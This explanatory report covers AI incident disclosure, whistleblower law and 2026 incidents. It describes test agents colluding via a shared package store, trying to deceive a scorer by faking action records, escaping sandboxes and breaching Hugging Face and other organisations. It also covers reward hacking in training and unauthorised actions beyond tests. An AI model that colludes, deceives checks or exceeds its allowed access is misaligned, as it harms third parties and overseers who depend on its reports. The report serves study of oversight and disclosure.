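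The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much assignment alone would achieve. Copying it in AI would also be difficult. An inspector can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but for most dangerous capabilities there is no known correct answer to check an evaluator's results against. Few qualified evaluators are available to assign, and those who already know a company's systems are often the most useful.

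### Employees who speak up

Employees may see a problem months before anyone outside the company, but they have usually signed confidentiality agreements. Some have also signed non-disparagement agreements, which ban them from criticising the company even when they reveal no secrets.

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign and expected to lose his shares. Sam Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then released most former employees from the agreements. The threat could still have silenced people who signed, because they didn't know whether the company would carry it out.

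The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. For example, an engineer who discovered that a model could deceive its testers might have had no illegal act to report.

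California's SB 53 and EU law now offer some protection:

| | SB 53 | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act |
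| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |

SB 53 protects an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, which the 2024 letter had asked for. But the danger must be extreme, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident. The law also leaves out contractors and most other staff. A salesperson who overheard that the company had hidden a test result would not be protected, and neither would an embedded evaluator, who works for another organisation. The law does not protect disclosures to journalists.

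The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with senior management at least quarterly. It is hard to tell so far whether employees trust these channels, because California's attorney general doesn't have to start publishing summaries of the reports received until 2027.

EU law covers far more people but fewer kinds of danger. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and the Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. However, someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule may have no protection. Many of the leading developers' staff work in the US, where the directive would be hard to enforce against an employer.

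### Where a report goes

People who avoid these penalties still have to reach someone who can act. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, interviewed 66 experts about how people would report dual-use capabilities, which they define as those that pose a serious risk to security or public safety but may also have defensive uses. They found a "reporting gap" in which companies feared that the government would leak their secrets, employees and contractors lacked protection, and there was no clear place to send a voluntary report. Even checking a result could be a crime, because someone who got a model to infer nuclear secrets might break the law by receiving them.

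O'Brien and colleagues propose that finders, including companies, evaluators and independent researchers, report to a single coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to "defenders", meaning agencies and companies that can reduce the danger. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an office of 15 people with an annual budget of about $8 million could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year.

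The plan is loosely based on how the software industry handles security flaws. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, the maker writes a patch, and the finder publishes the details once users have had time to install it. A coordinator can help when a flaw affects several companies. The secrecy is temporary because the patch removes the flaw.

A developer can't patch a capability the way it would patch a software bug. A bug can be fixed without making the program less useful, but a model uses the same skill to find security flaws for attackers and defenders, so removing that skill would also make the model less useful to defenders. The developer can train the model to refuse or limit who uses it, but a jailbreak may get around the refusals, and neither measure helps if someone steals the weights. Another company may also soon train a model with the same skill.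 Secrecy therefore only gives defenders a head start, and the information doesn't become safe to publish after a fixed period such as 90 days.

Much of the remedy therefore lies outside the model. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer discovers during training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts the US cybersecurity agency, which verifies the finding. The developer tightens its security, and government agencies use the model to find and fix weak points. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little. If the capability were biological, defenders might improve how companies that make DNA screen their orders.

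The system would work only if people agreed on what to report, and many of the experts considered existing definitions too vague. If the definitions stayed vague, companies worried about liability might report everything, while others might stay silent because they weren't sure the law would protect a particular report.

Only parts of a system for reporting AI risks exist. The Biden administration's executive order on AI required companies to report some test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His administration later made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the industry's main government contact for testing. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information with one another about threats and concerning capabilities. California has an office that accepts reports of critical safety incidents from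 developers and the public, but these reports generally don't cover a newly discovered capability that has not yet caused an incident.

Developers have also given selected partners early or restricted access to models with strong hacking capabilities. Techzine's *US blocks Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* mentions two such programmes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. If the participants use these models to repair their own systems, the programmes do part of what O'Brien and colleagues wanted, but the developer chooses who gets access first.

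In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' citizenship, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, the order was apparently a response to a report of a narrow jailbreak found by Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors.

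Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It had seen a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues had suggested that governments respond to a report by testing similar models to see how widespread the capability is. If Anthropic's account is right, officials either skipped that step or ignored the results. But the government may have had evidence it didn't share, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger.

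## Risks that came to light through incidents

Sometimes the first evidence of a danger is an incident in which a model does something harmful outside a test. Test results can leave doubt about whether the model would really act that way, and an incident removes that doubt. But someone still has to notice the incident, trace it to a model and tell people who can respond.

### What people can see after release

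A developer that runs a model on its own servers can record every request and answer, and search the records for signs of misuse. But it usually can't see how people use the answers elsewhere. If a user copies a program from a chat window and runs it on another computer, the developer doesn't see what the program does.

The victim of an attack sees the damage but not the attacker's requests to the model. When Hugging Face reported an intrusion in July 2026, it had logs of more than 17,000 actions by AI agents but didn't know which model had powered the agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it could have been a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model.

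Often only the user of an open-weight model has any record of how it was used. In its own investigation, for example, Hugging Face first sent the attackers' commands to commercial models for analysis, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they looked like an attack. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. The commercial providers had received some of the material Hugging Face was analyzing, but the developer of GLM-5.2 received none, and it would also receive nothing from a criminal who downloaded the model and ran it the same way.

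Public incident databases can't fill this gap because they collect events that someone has already reported. For example, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an AI-generated database entry about breaches between April and July. It is dated 1 September, a month after Anthropic disclosed the breaches.

Outsiders see the least of models that are never released. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on the code-sharing site GitHub. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared the danger of such models to that of a new aircraft crashing onto bystanders during a test flight.

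### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack began as a routine test of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents were supposed to work alone, in sandboxes cut off from the internet.

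METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reconstructs how agents responded to some tasks that were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they all shared a store of software packages where they could leave notes for one another. On 8 July, one agent set up what became the main message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

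Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. They could probably have submitted it and passed because, as METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented a check on how they had obtained it. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected such a check, so hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive it, such as replacing the target program or faking records of their own actions.

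The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package store, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and broke into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to METR, about 700 agents took part, including some that joined in although they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

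Investigators disagree about the agents' goal. Hugging Face's later reconstruction, quoted in Zvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, describes an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. METR had better evidence on this point because it could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only their actions.

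METR's evidence has weaknesses. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, and found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Agents had successfully faked some of their recorded actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts, although every case METR found was a small, obvious trial. OpenAI didn't copy the message board until 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR considers it unlikely that the agents altered the messages, but can't rule it out.

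The review also left out questions that matter for other models. OpenAI and METR agreed that the review would not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to cover such questions, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

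### Who noticed first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. An AI system that sorts security alerts flagged it, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered the connection because its agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

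OpenAI could have acted sooner, because signs of trouble had appeared over two months. In mid-May, agents in training began leaving each other notes in the package store. Around 26 May, some of them got onto the internet, which was forbidden, and an internal team saw both this and the notes. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

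On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the package store and took it out of service. The next day, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the flaws it had found and reported one to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and the new message board appeared a day later.

At OpenAI, the search for risks failed after someone had found the problem. Staff had seen the message board and forbidden internet access, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or grasp what it meant. OpenAI acknowledges that some signals could have triggered an earlier response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also stresses this. The signals look clearer in hindsight, since in June, agents misbehaving inside a hacking test may have looked like a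 problem with the test.

### Which earlier test could have caught it

An external test before release could not have caught the research model, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. Apollo Research proposes testing earlier, and had already argued for outside assessments of training runs shortly before the attack. After the attack, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that a capable misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already", according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

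The training record supports Apollo. Agents first wrote notes to each other during training. When OpenAI later reviewed the models' reasoning, it found that cheating had increased during the runs that led to the incident, and that training had rewarded some of it. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. An assessor with access to the training transcripts in May or June might have seen both the cheating and the message board.

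But OpenAI made these discoveries after the attack, when it had better methods and knew what to look for. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its own incidents revealed. It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a configuration error and no permitted solution. These tests should help to catch a repeat, but Anthropic added them in response to an incident rather than because a threat model had identified the risk.

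Testing agents one at a time would also have missed much of the danger. METR found cheating in its June tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a warning about that model but not a sign that hundreds of agents would organise themselves to cheat. More runs would not have revealed this if each agent still worked alone.

OpenAI also had an automatic review system in its commercial products that it was not using in the test. When it later ran this safeguard on records of the attack, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. In a separate test, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. These are OpenAI's own results, and catching a known attack is easier than catching a new one. The review system would also raise many false alarms in a test that requires hacking. A low rate per agent is less reassuring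 when a company launches tens of thousands of agents, since a single agent started the main message board.

Axios also quotes Chan, who thinks earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and better monitoring would help, but none would solve the underlying problem. Apollo's proposal will get a trial. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports on agreements, announced in November 2026, that are part of the wider move towards embedded evaluators. Under these agreements, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will see training data from selected models.

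### From event to disclosure

The delay before an incident became known varied from days to months:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester learned of it | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September (Australian government) |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (from Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
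| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (the organisations), 30 July (the public) |
| Google's Gemini | May | Unclear | September, when Google confirmed it |
| OpenAI's and another developer's models in a UK AISI test | From 25 July | 28 July | 3 August (OpenAI), 4 August (the public) |

The Australian government did not learn of the Medicare portal incident for 12 weeks, and Anthropic's earliest breach remained unknown for at least about three months. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that AI companies often disclosed such cases weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

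Anthropic found its three breaches because OpenAI's disclosure led it to check its own records (Willison, 2026). It started the review on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day. The breaches involved only six of 141,006 test runs, so a random check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions (State of AI, *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*), so without OpenAI's disclosure the breaches might still be unknown.

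The table leaves out incidents that nobody has found, so it can't show how common such incidents are. It also makes the typical delay look too short, because incidents that take a long time to discover are less likely to be in it yet.

Suppose ten incidents happen at the start of every month from January to October. Five come to light after one month and five after nine months, so the true average delay is five months. By the end of October, people would know about 45 of the quick cases, but only the five slow ones from January. The average delay in the known cases would be:

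(45 × 1 + 5 × 9) / 50 = 1.8 months

Half of the 100 incidents would still be unknown, nearly all of them slow cases. The known cases also overrepresent victims who are good at detecting intrusions. Hugging Face had an AI system monitoring its security logs, which a small company or local clinic may not have.

### When the test causes the incident

Several of these incidents happened because someone was testing whether a model was dangerous. Testers switch off a model's safeguards and instruct it to attack a target so that they can measure what it can do. If the test environment fails to contain the model, it can use those capabilities against real systems.

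OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, but the models in Anthropic's three incidents got onto the internet through a configuration error in an outside company's test environment. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar error at Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access and given them a fictional target, but the target's name matched a real web address. One model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

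AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It told them which simulated networks to attack, but not what they could do on the open internet. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, Sol reused a login token that another developer's agent had left exposed. AISI detected the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour. Better instructions may prevent some such events, as they did in AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra.

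Testers could also cut off internet access, but this makes the test less like a real attack and may understate what the model can do. They could store the necessary tools inside the sandbox instead, although at OpenAI the agents escaped through the store of software packages.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It soon restarted its own tests, but suspended outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks. Reuters reported on 31 August that the outside evaluations had resumed with new safeguards. The pause was reasonable, but while it lasted, outsiders could not test those models for dangerous hacking skills. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers its three breaches and the AISI case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

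OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and cut off outside network access from the research system that had hosted it. On 4 August, the company announced a review of its rules for tests by outside partners. The review covers which tests count as high-risk, when testers may have internet access or weaker safeguards, how they must isolate and monitor the models, when they must stop, and how quickly they must report an incident.

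### Duties to report incidents

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and the code of practice sets deadlines for the first report. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

| Rule | Kind of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
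| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

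These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so any deadline for Anthropic's April breach would have started in July. The rules speed up reporting but do little to help developers discover incidents sooner, because a developer that never searches its records may never have a deadline to meet.

It is also unclear how well the definitions fit the incidents of 2026. Most categories of critical safety incident under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI's agents tried to fake their records during a test of hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether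 the incident qualifies. The EU rules apply to models on the European market, which leaves room for dispute about whether they cover a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

Officials receive these reports in confidence. California must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Until then, the public depends mostly on what companies choose to disclose. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promises to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to CNA.

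### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit relies on a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a community.

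Bonta described the attack as one of "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents are confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been minor. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

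OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned agents, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers have had similar incidents, but that doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI ignored warnings or misled the public.

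The figure of 80 can't show whether OpenAI is more dangerous than its rivals, because a company that searches its records thoroughly and reports everything will have a higher count than one that doesn't look. Using the count as evidence of danger could therefore discourage other companies from reporting. However, the state also accuses OpenAI of hiding the true extent of the problem.

The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, so the orders and the loss of profits would matter far more to OpenAI. No court has ruled on the claims yet.
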